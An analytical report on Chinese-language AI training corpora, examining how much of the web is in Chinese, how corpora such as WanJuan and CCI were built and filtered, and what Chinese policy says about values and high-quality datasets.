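# China's Chinese-language AI training corpora and the question of value bias

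## How little of the web is in Chinese, and why that raises a worry about values

Since 2023, Chinese laboratories, industry alliances and government bodies have built and released large collections of text, called corpora, for training artificial intelligence. Much of the text is in Chinese, and some corpora also include images or video. Some of their makers want models that handle Chinese better, or data for a particular industry. Others worry about value bias, a model's tendency to favour one society's moral or political views. They say that models trained mostly on English text absorb Western values.

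Developers build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in stages. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from web pages, books, news, papers and computer code. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, which shapes how it answers. In *大模型训练数据白皮书*, a 2024 white paper on training data from Alibaba's research institute, Fu, Wang and colleagues call for "broad" text in pretraining and "aligned" text in fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, people write good answers for the model to copy, then score and rank the model's own attempts so that it learns which phrasing they prefer.

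Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a free, regularly updated copy of a large part of the public web. The non-profit that runs it, also called Common Crawl, counted 2.14 billion pages in its August 2026 crawl. Developers usually filter this material before using it. According to Fu and colleagues, OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of raw data down to 570 gigabytes for GPT-3, or about one-eightieth.

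### From scarce text to Western values

In *推动 AI 高质量数据集建设 促进数据资源开发利用*, an article from a Chinese institute that studies the information industry, Wang and Zhi (2024) argue that Chinese developers train mainly on open English corpora because Chinese makes up a small share of the text online. They say this tilts the developers' models towards Western thinking.

Of these steps, only the scarcity of Chinese text is based on measurement. To support the reliance on English, Wang and Zhi point out that the best-known open corpora are mostly English, but they don't break down any Chinese model's training data by language. They assert the tilt towards the West in half a sentence, without evidence.

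Fu and colleagues argue that Chinese models lack text that carries Chinese values. They do not think that a shortage of Chinese text as such holds the models back. Machine translation can fill gaps in factual material, because a fact about the physical world is the same in either language, and carefully ordering the languages a model is trained on can help it learn from the scarcer one. But even a perfect translation of an English opinion piece keeps the outlook of the original. A language model reproduces the statistical patterns of its sources, so it ends up with something like their authors' leanings. Fu and colleagues say the material in short supply is classical texts, books on traditional culture and the output of mainstream media.

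This mechanism is reasonable, but it is an inference from how models work, and Fu and colleagues cite no experiment to support it. Their own account of training also leaves room for doubt. If fine-tuning is partly meant to bring a model's values into line with what people want, it might remove a bias acquired in pretraining.

Zhang, Li and Li, researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology, gave an early example of the worry in their 2023 paper *ChatGPT 中文性能测评与风险应对*. They tested ChatGPT on nine Chinese datasets covering four language tasks. It did about as well as Chinese models at judging sentiment, beat the Chinese model WeLM on two summarising datasets, and did worse than Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan at reading comprehension. These mixed results hardly suggest that ChatGPT was severely short of Chinese training data.

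The paper's remarks on risk have drawn more attention than its scores. In *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*, a New York Times analysis from August 2026, Pierson and Wang recount that the chatbot described the basketball player Yao Ming as the first Chinese woman to play professionally in the United States, and confused *Journey to the West* with *Dream of the Red Chamber*, novels written two centuries apart. The researchers also complained of "biased commentary about China" and objected that ChatGPT "would not evade or refuse to answer political questions about China".

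These complaints should be considered separately. A shortage of Chinese data could well explain the mistake about Yao Ming, though early chatbots also made mistakes on subjects with plenty of English coverage. The biased commentary is the complaint about values. The lack of refusals is a different issue from either, because developers mostly teach a model to decline questions during fine-tuning, whatever the language of its corpus. The researchers tested only one finished American product. To show that scarce Chinese text caused the biased commentary, they would have needed to compare two models that differed in little besides their Chinese text. ChatGPT has also changed many times since the test, as Pierson and Wang note.

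### Counting Chinese on the web

The most commonly cited figure for the Chinese-language share of the world's websites is 1.3%. Fu and colleagues give this figure, against 59.8% for English, without naming a source. Wang and Zhi repeat both numbers. Elsewhere in their article, they cite Web Technology Surveys (W3Techs), a service that tracks the technologies and languages websites use, for figures covering a longer period. They report that the Chinese share fell from 4.3% in 2013 to 1.3% in 2024, while the English share rose from 50.6% to 60.6%.

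W3Techs counts websites whose content language it knows, so a shop with ten pages counts as much as an encyclopedia with ten million. The share therefore doesn't directly measure how much text exists. Later accounts often leave out this limit. The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026), for example, presents the same number as 1.3% of "global web content".

The English figure has also dropped. In W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), English stays between 49.2% and 49.7% from August 2025 to August 2026, and Chinese between 1.1% and 1.3%. The "59.8%" and "about 49%" in circulation therefore come from the same series at different dates. Ten points is a lot for the web to shift in a year or so, and a change in how W3Techs samples sites or detects languages seems the likelier explanation. If so, some of the earlier fall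 in Chinese may be an artefact as well. W3Techs' *Distribution of content languages among websites that use China as server location* (2026) also suggests a measurement problem, because it classes 32.8% of the sites on servers in China as English. Exporters' catalogues might account for part of that share, but it is hard to believe that they account for all of it.

For its language statistics, Common Crawl instead counts pages, classifying each by the main language its software detects. Chinese has a larger share by this measure. *How China's tech companies cope with poor data quality* (2024), from the consultancy Sinolytics, and *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) both put Chinese's share above 5%. *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (Cowhig, 2026) gives the lowest and latest figure, but it deserves a little less trust than the others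 because it is a translator's blog post whose numbers Cowhig compiled with ChatGPT.

Page counts are also distorted, because a crawler can count only the pages it reaches. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content". Its domain statistics list the sixteen most common endings of web addresses, which include Russia's .ru and Japan's .jp but not China's .cn (Common Crawl, 2026). This only hints that the crawler misses much of the Chinese web, because many Chinese sites use .com.

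Direct counts may understate how much of the web is in Chinese. *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, puts Chinese almost level with English across the whole web but far behind on the million most visited sites. OBDILCI attributes the gap to a bias towards European languages in the popularity rankings used to choose those sites. Its whole-web figure is an estimate that differs greatly from every direct count, so it is better evidence of how uncertain the share is than of the share itself.

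None of these sources measures what Chinese developers train their models on. The one official statement on this came at a press conference in August 2025, when Liu Liehong said that most Chinese models now train on data that is more than 60% Chinese, and some on up to 80%, according to TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025). GMT8 Press' *The proportion of Chinese data used for training AI models* (2025) wrongly attributes the statement to the National Bureau of Statistics. Xinhua's *China's data industry more than doubles in market size during 2021-2025 period* (2025) identifies Liu as head of the National Data Administration, the government body in charge of data policy, and says he spoke on 14 August.

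| Unit | Chinese | English | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 1.3% | 59.8% | 2024 | Fu and colleagues |
| Websites | 1.3% | 49.5% | August 2026 | W3Techs |
| Pages in Common Crawl | 5.2% | 43.2% | September 2024 | Sinolytics |
| Pages in Common Crawl | 5.6% | 42.1% | February 2026 | *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* |
| Pages in Common Crawl | 4.2% | 42% | September 2026 | Cowhig |
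| Pages on the million most visited sites | 2.8% | 21.8% | April 2026 | OBDILCI |
| Pages on the whole web (estimate) | 19.0% | 20.1% | April 2026 | OBDILCI |
| Training data of most Chinese models | over 60%, in some cases up to 80% | no figure | August 2025 | TechNode |

Liu's numbers are hard to reconcile with the argument from scarcity. In 2024 Wang and Zhi wrote that Chinese models train mainly on English, but a year later Liu said that most of them train mainly on Chinese. Perhaps the mix changed that fast, or perhaps the two statements concern different models or different stages of training. TechNode does not specify whether the 60% is a share of documents, bytes or tokens, each of which would give a different figure. Liu was also presenting his own agency's field as a success, at an event about China's digital achievements, and he named no models that an outsider could check.

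### From a web share to a training mix

Suppose a developer takes a crawl with 42% English and 4.2% Chinese pages and throws away every other language. Chinese then makes up 4.2 parts in 46.2, or 9% of the mix. To reach Liu's 60%, the developer has to give each Chinese page a weight *w* such that

4.2*w* / (4.2*w* + 42) = 0.6

which gives *w* = 15. For 80% the weight is 40.

A developer can balance Chinese and English in the training data in several ways. It can show the model each Chinese page fifteen times for every showing of an English one, or keep only one English page in fifteen, which shrinks the two-language corpus to less than a sixth of its size. It can also add Chinese text from outside the crawl, such as books, academic papers, government documents, encyclopedias and social media. The ratios are rough because pages vary in length, but the order of magnitude holds.

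It also treats them as equal in quality, but the quality of the Chinese pages is poor. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, sampled the Chinese part of Common Crawl for each year from 2021 to 2026. They trained a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, on each sample to find frequent strings of characters. They then used a language model with web search to sort those strings into categories. In the 2026 sample, 79.5% of the tokens with three or more Chinese characters fell into categories such as adult content, online gambling and meaningless fragments, up from 38.0% in 2025.

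Those percentages overstate the share of rubbish in the text as a whole. The count leaves out most ordinary Chinese words because they have only one or two characters, and the headings also include the names of popular games. Still, if half the Chinese pages were unusable and all the English ones were fine, the weight in the example would double to 30. So repeating the crawl's Chinese pages is not an attractive plan. In the same audit, curated corpora such as WanJuan and CCI3 were below 1%.

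A developer who uses an open crawl and makes no special effort to change the mix of languages gets about as much Chinese as the web contains, and so ends up with a mostly English corpus. But we can't infer a particular developer's mix from the web share, because a company that already discards most of its raw data can discard a larger share of the English than of the Chinese.

Even a reliable figure for the share of Chinese text in the training data would not show whose values that text reflects. Machine translations from English count as Chinese text, and Fu and colleagues' objection to translated values applies to them. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one, raises the same problem. Pierson and Wang cite Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, as saying that Chinese laboratories rely heavily on distillation, partly because they lack enough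 useful data. Chinese-language answers from an American model would raise the Chinese share and carry over any leanings that model has.

### Why open Chinese text is scarce

Wang and Zhi write that more than 900 million internet users in China moved from websites to mobile apps over the past decade, and that app companies then cut their links to the open web to protect their data. Many apps do not work in a browser, require an account, or block outside search engines. The Next Web reports that the messaging app WeChat and the video app Douyin do not share data with outside developers. Sinolytics notes that the shortage of training data affects start-ups most, because the apps' owners, Tencent and ByteDance, can train on what their own users write. Older Chinese pages have often vanished because nobody in China archived them over the years as Common Crawl did for the English web.

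Government data is also siloed in departments that do not share it with each other. Fu and colleagues give the example of the courts, which put more than 23 million judgments online in 2020 but only 3 million in 2023 up to December, and planned a new database for 2024 that only court staff could search. Lin (2025), in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, likewise blames business practice, regulation and closed public data. The National Data Administration wants to break up the silos under a national dataset plan that runs to 2028.

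Books are harder to include because their owners may not agree to their use. Wang and Zhi count roughly 200,000 ancient titles in China, less than 30% of which exist in digital form. Developers who want modern works face licence fees or a flat refusal. Huaxia Publishing House recently printed a notice in a new translation, forbidding any use of the book for AI training and threatening legal action.

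Fu and colleagues also blame those who govern the Chinese internet for relying too heavily on deletion, which they say leaves the web with little good open text that carries Chinese values. This criticism is surprising in a white paper from a large Chinese company.

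## What the open Chinese corpora contain and how they were filtered

Several Chinese institutions have responded to the shortage of open text by collecting and cleaning their own. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, makes the WanJuan series. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) makes WuDaoCorpora and the later Chinese Corpora Internet (CCI) series. The Cyber Security Association of China makes the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus under the guidance of the internet regulator. Some of the documentation mentions values or trust and can be compared with how the makers processed the data.

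### What WanJuan contains

Shanghai AI Laboratory released WanJuan 1.0 on 14 August 2023 under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use with attribution, according to SourcePulse's *WanJuan1.0 by opendatalab*, a third-party summary of the project's GitHub page. He, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *WanJuan*, put its size at more than two terabytes. Over 40% of that is video, consisting of about a thousand programmes from the state-owned broadcasters China Media Group and Shanghai Media Group. One sample is a news item about Yao Ming entering the Basketball Hall of Fame. The corpus also includes 22 million documents that combine text with images. Articles by individual users take up over half of the storage for these documents, and material from official news outlets takes up only 5%.

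The remaining terabyte is plain text, in 624 million documents. English web pages make up 61% of the documents, but Chinese text takes up 57% of the storage because the Chinese documents are larger on average. Whether WanJuan's text is mostly English or mostly Chinese therefore depends on the unit, and Liu Liehong's figure of 60% for Chinese models is ambiguous in the same way. Most of the Chinese text is ordinary web pages (505 gigabytes), followed by legal documents (35), news (20), patents (17), exam questions (4) and textbooks (2). News and textbooks, the categories closest to the kinds of text that Fu and colleagues find in short supply, make up about 4% of the Chinese text.

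The follow-up, *WanJuan-CC*, contains no Chinese. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) wanted a safer and cleaner English corpus, so they started from 68 billion English documents in Common Crawl and kept one trillion tokens, of which they released 100 billion. In their tests, small models trained on WanJuan-CC did better than those trained on RefinedWeb, an existing English corpus.

In January 2025 the laboratory turned to other languages with *WanJuanSiLu* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a corpus for "low-resource" languages, meaning those with little training text. *Silu* means Silk Road. The laboratory's data platform, OpenDataLab, lists Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese, with 300 billion tokens in total. Russian does not fit the label well, since it is one of the most common languages on the web. The stated purpose is to help people build multilingual models, though officials also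 plan to export Chinese datasets.

He and colleagues write that the laboratory used WanJuan 1.0 to train its own model, InternLM. According to the technical abstract reproduced in Language Log's *InternLM*, the model was trained on 1.6 trillion tokens. WanJuan-CC averages about 4.45 bytes per token. At that rate, WanJuan 1.0's text would come to some 230 billion tokens, about a seventh of InternLM's total. The bytes-per-token figure comes from English text, so it is only approximate for Chinese, but most of InternLM's training data evidently came from elsewhere, unless the laboratory repeated WanJuan many times.

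### How the laboratory filtered the text

He and colleagues cleaned WanJuan 1.0's text in four steps. In the first, they extracted readable text from the raw web files and used a program to detect its language. After that, they processed Chinese and English separately.

Next they applied fixed rules, dropping documents that had fewer than three sentences or three paragraphs, or an unusual average word length. They also deleted paragraphs containing words like "JavaScript", which usually means that page code has slipped into the text. Another rule removed documents whose most frequent word was not alphabetic. That rule can hardly have applied to Chinese, which has no alphabet, and He and colleagues do not give the Chinese equivalents.

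The third step was deduplication. The usual method is to cut each document into short overlapping sequences of words and measure how many sequences two documents share:

similarity = sequences found in both / distinct sequences found in either

Suppose two news reports each have 100 sequences and share 90 of them. Together they have 110 distinct sequences, so their similarity is 90/110, or 0.82. He and colleagues deleted text with a similarity above 0.8, so they would delete one of the reports. If the reports shared only 85 sequences, the similarity would be 0.74 and they would keep both. Comparing hundreds of millions of documents pair by pair is impractical, so the team used MinHash, which reduces each document to a short numerical signature. Documents with similar signatures are probably near-copies.

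Finally, they trained classifiers, small programs that sort text into categories. One group screened for pornography, violence, gambling, attacks and "other toxic themes". Another screened for poor-quality text, such as advertising and randomly generated text. Both groups had separate Chinese and English versions.

Jin and colleagues describe the filtering of the English sequel in more detail. They blocked about 13 million web domains and 36,289 words, masked personal details such as phone numbers, and trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments. The classifier's training examples came from a public competition on Kaggle, an American platform, so the Chinese laboratory took part of its definition of harmful English from an American dataset, with labels such as "threat", "insult" and "identity hate".

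### The phrase "mainstream Chinese values"

SourcePulse says WanJuan 1.0 was processed with algorithms and manual evaluation, "ensuring alignment with mainstream Chinese values". "Mainstream values" is the official term for the values that the Party and state endorse, so this appears to be a strong claim. But SourcePulse is a third party, so its summary is weak evidence of the laboratory's exact wording.

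He and colleagues use the term "value alignment" instead of that phrase, and define it in brackets as filtering out pornography, violence and bias. The paper describes classifiers for pornography and violence but none for bias. It mentions manual verification without explaining who did it, what the checkers looked for or how much they rejected. It describes no filter for political content and no measurement of the values in the text, before or after cleaning.

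On this evidence, "value alignment" in WanJuan 1.0 mostly means removing material that an American developer might also remove. Jin and colleagues' comparison includes Dolma, an American corpus that is also filtered for toxicity. The laboratory may have used political keyword lists that it chose not to describe. SourcePulse records a "security upgrade and further cleaning" in October 2023, with no details, and lists the image-and-text portion at 140 gigabytes, while the paper lists 200. The difference could reflect a substantial deletion or a different way of counting.

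WanJuan came out the day before China's interim rules on generative AI took effect. Those rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so the promise of aligned data may simply have been meant to reassure companies that had to comply, without referring to any particular step in the cleaning.

### BAAI and its "trusted sources"

WuDaoCorpora dates from 2021, before ChatGPT made chatbots' values a public issue. *WuDaoCorpus2.0 Base Corpus*, a guide for users of the PaddleNLP language-processing toolkit, gives the full collection as 3 terabytes, while BAAI gives it as more than 5. Both give the open part as 200 gigabytes. BAAI drew on news, encyclopedias, forums, blogs and academic papers, and selected web pages by the proportion of words on the page and whether the page's code was intact. The guide includes two sample documents, one about a sixteenth-century Japanese warlord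 and the other an interview promoting a private tutoring company.

BAAI launched the CCI series on 29 November 2023. *CCI Data*, its description of the first version, cites "quality and security risks" in popular public datasets and a particular lack of good Chinese ones. It says the CCI text comes from "high-quality, trustworthy sources from internet sites within mainland China". For CCI 2.0, which has 179 million documents and takes up 531 gigabytes, BAAI shortened this to "trusted sources", a phrase repeated in *CCI3 Data* for version 3.0. The descriptions promise strict cleaning and deduplication but do not say what makes a source trusted, so the wording would fit either a list of state media or a list of sites with little spam.

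The best-documented filter in the series is for quality. In *CCI3.0-HQ*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a two-stage process to select 500 gigabytes from version 3.0. They then trained a small model from scratch on 100 billion tokens of this selection. Across ten benchmarks, it outperformed models trained on unfiltered CCI3.0 and on SkyPile, another Chinese web corpus.

The series became bilingual with CCI4.0, and BAAI promised better reasoning in the subtitle. BAAI's *CCI4.0* lists the parts as appearing between May and September 2025. BAAI's *CCI4.0-M2 v1 Dataset Documentation* lists 5.2 terabytes of Chinese web pages and 22.5 terabytes of English ones in the base set. It also gives the base set's total size as 3,000 gigabytes, which cannot be right because the listed components add up to about 30,000, so the figure is probably missing a zero.

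The Chinese text in CCI4.0 comes partly from fourteen institutions, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Meituan and Moonshot AI, and partly from existing open datasets. European researchers and the company Hugging Face built two of these datasets, HPLT and FineWeb-2, from worldwide crawls, so the series no longer draws only on sites within mainland China. Most of the English text comes from Nemotron-CC, a filtered version of Common Crawl made by the American chip company Nvidia. For licensing reasons, BAAI releases only its own quality scores and other metadata for that part, and users have to fetch the text themselves. BAAI releases Chinese material under the permissive Apache licence where it can, and puts datasets with stricter or mixed terms in a separate release.

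BAAI also used language models to rewrite some of the text and generate more. As with distillation, this raises doubts about whose outlook the text reflects.

### A corpus built only for quality

The company OpenCSG built a Chinese corpus with Tsinghua University. In *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus*, Yu, Dai and colleagues (2025) say they built it because Chinese training data was scarce and of poor quality. They do not mention Western values. They call WuDaoCorpora and CCI "relatively coarse".

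They had Qwen2, a Chinese language model, rate one million samples from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a smaller program to imitate the ratings, used it to score the whole pool, and discarded everything below 3. In the pool for their second version, only 17.5% scored at least 3. That version has 420 billion tokens, and its sources include WanJuan 1.0, CCI3 and WuDaoCorpora. CCI4.0 also uses WanJuan's Chinese text, so adding up the advertised sizes of the open corpora would count some text several times.

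To test the first version, Yu and colleagues trained two models with two billion parameters each, one on the filtered text and the other on an equally large random sample from the same sources. After about 45,000 training steps, the first model pulled well ahead on C-Eval and CMMLU, two sets of exam questions in Chinese. In a second experiment, textbook-style chapters written by a model brought only a small gain. The comparison with the random sample is good evidence that filtering helps a model learn facts, but exam scores don't measure whether it also changes the model's values. Chinese textbooks go through official review, so a filter that favours textbook-like prose might also favour official views, even if nobody intended it to.

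### The regulator-backed corpus

The Chinese Internet Basic Corpus has the closest ties to the state. The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens* describes version 1.0, from 2023, as a dataset for training models that reflect the government's political views. The article does not explain how the text was selected, so its headline is based on who published the corpus rather than on an analysis of the contents. The publisher's ties to the state are still a reason to expect political screening.

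Version 4.0 was released on 15 September 2026 at a cybersecurity event in Jinan. According to IT之家's *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026), it holds 120 gigabytes. The association worked on it with the national internet emergency response centre and companies including Baidu, iFlytek and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Users must register and verify their identity before they can download or request the data. The announcement promises "trusted data" (可信数据) and strict processing, again without explaining either. It presents the corpus as support for model training and the AI industry, and does not mention values or the West.

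### What counts as unsafe data

A national standard describes more exactly the content that Chinese developers are supposed to look for. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the March 2024 draft as *National Standard of the People's Republic of China* (2025). The government issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy of the full text by that November, so the details below could have changed.

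The draft covers both pretraining and fine-tuning data and lists 29 kinds of risk. It classes eight as violations of socialist core values, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, harm to "the image of the state", terrorism, pornography, and false and harmful information. Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or age. The other twelve cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and harms to individuals such as defamation and breaches of privacy.

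Companies that offer generative AI services must record where their data comes from and screen it with keywords, classifiers and manual checks. The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of the eight political and moral risks, and companies should update it weekly. To pass, a company must have people read at least 4,000 samples from its data, and at least 96% of them must be free of unsafe content. It must also check at least a tenth of the data by machine, and at least 98% of that portion must be free of unsafe content.

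These thresholds allow a lot of forbidden text. In a corpus the size of CCI 2.0, 4% would be about seven million documents. The draft requires developers to filter out unsafe samples they have already identified, but only "adequately", so a pretraining corpus could pass with some unsafe text still in it.

The draft is far more political than WanJuan's published classifiers, but it still deals only with what developers should remove. A company could remove every call for separatism from an English corpus and keep thousands of essays that take individual choice for granted in marriage, work or religion. The cleaned text would satisfy the censors but might do nothing about the Western outlook that worries Fu and colleagues. To change that outlook, the company would have to add different texts or give some texts more weight.

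### How much a small corpus can do

| Corpus | Date | Size | Language | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WuDaoCorpora, open part | 2021 | 200 GB | Chinese | PaddleNLP |
| WanJuan 1.0, text only | August 2023 | 1,020 GB | 57% Chinese by storage, the rest English | He and colleagues |
| Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 1.0 | 2023 | 50 billion tokens | Chinese | The Decoder |
| WanJuan-CC, open part | February 2024 | 100 billion tokens | English | Jin and colleagues |
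| OpenCSG, second version of its filtered web text | January 2025 | 420 billion tokens | Chinese | Yu and colleagues |
| CCI4.0, web pages in the base set | 2025 | 5.2 TB and 22.5 TB | Chinese and English | BAAI |
| Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0 | September 2026 | 120 GB | Chinese | IT之家 |

English makes up about four-fifths of the web text in CCI4.0, the largest corpus here. To reach a mix that is 60% Chinese, a developer who used all of it would have to deliberately give each Chinese page a weight of about 6.5, compared with 15 for raw Common Crawl.

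The regulator-backed corpus is 120 gigabytes, about 2% of the size of CCI4.0's Chinese web pages. If a token takes three to five bytes, the corpus holds 24 to 40 billion tokens. That is around 2% of what InternLM was trained on in 2023, and developers now use far more. The Decoder concluded that version 1.0 was probably too small to train a capable model alone, and version 4.0 probably is too.

A developer can increase a small corpus's share of the training text by repeating it. If a developer included the 120 gigabytes about five times alongside CCI4.0's Chinese pages, they would make up a tenth of the Chinese text. Developers also often save their best material for the end of pretraining, which uses less text, so a small set can make up a larger share.

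A small corpus can also help to select a larger one. Jin and colleagues explain that the makers of RedPajama, an open English corpus, trained a classifier with Wikipedia articles as good examples and random web pages as bad ones, then used it to score the rest of the web. A developer could use officially approved text as the good examples instead, and so favour pages that resemble it across several terabytes. This would give 120 gigabytes of text an influence out of proportion to its size, though none of the makers discussed here describes doing it.

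The size of the regulator-backed corpus hardly limits its use in fine-tuning. OpenCSG's set of practice conversations has about 70,000 entries, which even at ten kilobytes each would be less than 1% of the size of that corpus. The obstacle is the format, because fine-tuning usually needs questions with good answers. A collection of articles has to be converted into that form first, though a language model can do much of the work.

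The researchers who set out most openly to change a model's values have worked at this smaller scale. *CMV-LLM* criticizes existing models for "significant value bias" and fine-tunes one on selected Chinese data to fit China's mainstream values. *CVC* (2025) presents its collection of explicit Chinese value rules as a corrective to Western bias and includes 400,000 moral dilemmas for testing and aligning models. In the web corpora, by contrast, the values depend on which text passes the filters.

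## What officials, alliances and scholars say the data is for

A corpus's filters show what its makers kept out, but readers have to look to policy papers, speeches and launch announcements to learn why they built it and why the government backs such work. Some of these sources present values as the aim. Others treat acceptable values as one condition of good data, alongside accuracy and scale, and many don't mention values.

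### An economic programme with a political condition

The National Data Administration's programme for high-quality datasets is by far the largest effort. Officially, the term covers training data of any type, in any field, that meets a set standard. The programme grew out of economic planning, and Chinese planners class data as a factor of production, like land or labour. At the end of 2023 the agency and sixteen other government bodies issued the *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"*, which aims to get more data flowing in fields such as manufacturing, farming, finance and healthcare, and to train models for individual sectors on it. A year later the agency, two ministries and the National Development and Reform Commission (2025), the main economic planner, issued a policy to develop data labelling as an industry.

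In August 2025 six state research bodies published guidelines for building the datasets. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, the guidelines describe six steps: working out what data a model needs, planning, collecting, preprocessing, labelling, and testing the dataset on a model. The rest of SESEC's summary covers engineering, costs and quality control. The agency also released a list of 104 exemplary datasets that month. The Jiangsu government's *Four Projects from Jiangsu Make the List of National Exemplary High-quality Dataset Cases* (2025) names some of them, including data for inspecting power plants and a collection of public credit files.

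The technical standards, also from August 2025, include requirements about values. Hoffman (2026) finds that they define a high-quality dataset in both technical and political terms, in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. On the technical side, the data must be processed so that developers can train a model on it directly, and it must effectively improve the model's performance. The standards also name five dimensions of quality: large scale, robust security, good results, wide application and a "correct" viewpoint. A compliance rule bans content that violates socialist core values, discriminates, breaks commercial law or infringes other people's rights. These categories match the ones in the draft safety standard for training data, so the drafters probably borrowed them.

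It is unclear whether the "correct" viewpoint only restates the ban or favours data that supports the official line. Either way, it can't mean much for vibration readings from a turbine.

Hoffman also argues that the programme serves social control as well as growth. The better evidence for this is the arrangements for tracking and sharing data. A national platform, on trial since 29 April 2026, catalogues datasets that many institutions hold separately, and state-supervised exchanges record data trades. This concern is different from value bias, because better public-security databases could tighten surveillance without affecting how a chatbot answers a question about democracy.

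### What the 2026 plan asks for

The agency published a draft plan for industry datasets on 15 April 2026 and the final version on 8 June. *事关数据赋能人工智能发展 国家层面首次系统部署* (2026), from the state broadcaster's CCTV News, calls it the first systematic national plan for using data to advance AI. The final text, which the business outlet Yicai printed in *国家数据局印发实施方案，推进行业高质量数据集建设行动* (2026), lists 19 sectors, from scientific research and manufacturing to weather services and social credit. It adds five newer fields: the low-altitude economy (drones and other low-flying aircraft), robots, self-driving vehicles, marine technology and biomanufacturing. By the end of 2028 the agency wants "a batch" of datasets proven in use, along with model applications, leading data companies, trained specialists, tools and standards. The plan sets no numerical targets for these goals, so it will be hard to say in 2028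 whether the agency has met them.

No sector target calls for more Chinese-language text, and no measure mentions Western values. The closest is item 16, on ethics, which calls for a "value orientation" that benefits society and for safeguards against bias and discrimination throughout the building of a dataset. This sounds more like fairness between groups within China, because the item also mentions the varied needs of different parts of society and spreading the benefits to everyone. A reader already worried about Western bias could still take the clause as covering it.

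The August 2025 standards separate general-knowledge datasets, drawn from encyclopedias and internet platforms, from two kinds of industry dataset, one drawn from papers, reports and official documents and the other from organisations' internal systems. The plan defines its subject as the two industry kinds, so it is not mainly about general web corpora such as WanJuan and CCI, which are the most relevant to a chatbot's outlook.

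Labelling would be a natural place to work on values, because people who write and rank answers during fine-tuning directly shape how a model responds. The agency describes labelling as a way of putting "knowledge and experience" into data. It wants certified experts to do more labelling during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) to supply specialist knowledge and reasoning, and it does not include political judgement in its list of skills.

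The plan changed in several ways between the April draft and the final version. The National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), in CSET's translation of the April draft, listed 18 sectors and did not include social credit. It also proposed to "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use under copyright". The final version drops that phrase and refers to better rules for licensing works and sharing the income. For anyone trying to add modern Chinese books to a corpus, this change matters more than the ethics clause because it leaves publishers in a stronger position to refuse or to charge. A third change concerns moving datasets across borders and is relevant to the dispute over exports discussed below.

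Press coverage mostly presented the plan as a response to data scarcity. *The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026), a South China Morning Post report, discusses it alongside a worldwide shortage of training data and the government's drive to put AI into every industry. Liu Liehong, the agency's head, has emphasised the commercial side. In a March speech at the China Development Forum, Liu said AI use in China had grown from 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024 to more than 140 trillion, and called tokens a "settlement unit" between technology and commercial demand (World Internet Conference, 2026). At a press conference the next day, Liu said the push to build datasets was speeding up the commercialisation of AI.

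### Too much data to be prose

The programme's published totals have grown very fast. For the second half of 2025, People's Daily reported more than 500 petabytes (PB, a thousand terabytes each) of high-quality datasets (Wang, 2025, *我国已建成高质量数据集总量超500PB*), and Xinhua reported more than 890 PB across more than 100,000 datasets (Gao, 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*). The latest figure is around 120,000 datasets (Xinhua, 2026, *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets*).

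| Date | Datasets | Total volume | Average per dataset | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | over 35,000 | over 400 PB | about 11 TB | Hoffman |
| September 2025 | no figure | over 500 PB | no figure | Wang |
| December 2025 | over 100,000 | over 890 PB | about 9 TB | Gao |
| June 2026 | about 120,000 | over 1,565 PB | about 13 TB | Xinhua |

The average for June 2026 is simply the volume divided by the count:

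1,565,000 TB / 120,000 = 13 TB

The Chinese web pages in CCI4.0, the largest of the open corpora, take up 5.2 terabytes. The average official dataset is two and a half times that size, and there are 120,000 of them. Xinhua also puts their total size at 547 times the digital resources of the National Library of China. There isn't enough Chinese writing in existence to fill that much space, so most of the data must be something else, such as video, images, sensor readings and scientific measurements.

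However, the average could be high even if most of the datasets were small. If 1,500 video collections held a petabyte each, the other 118,500 datasets would share 65 petabytes, or about half a terabyte apiece, and many of those could be text. The figures show what kind of data takes up the most space, but not what most of the datasets contain.

Lu Chuncong, who heads an institute for the industrial internet, says that a medium-sized smart factory has 1,200 to 1,500 points where people, machines and materials generate data, according to a Securities Times report on the plan, Guo's *国家数据局出手 六大行动给AI装上“优质数据引擎”* (2026). China has more than six million manufacturers, and Lu thinks they have barely begun to use this data. Liu told an industry fair in May that high-quality datasets are a key foundation for robots that perceive, decide and act, according to Xinhua's *National Data Administration*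 (2026).

Much of the growth probably comes from institutions registering data they already held. To go from 35,000 datasets to 100,000 in six months, they would have had to finish more than 350 a day. Xinhua's figures also imply that the total grew by less than 100 petabytes in the first quarter of 2026 and by almost 600 in the second, when the national platform began its trial. Existing data could still be useful to developers if they can access it, but the increase is weak evidence of how much new training material China has made.

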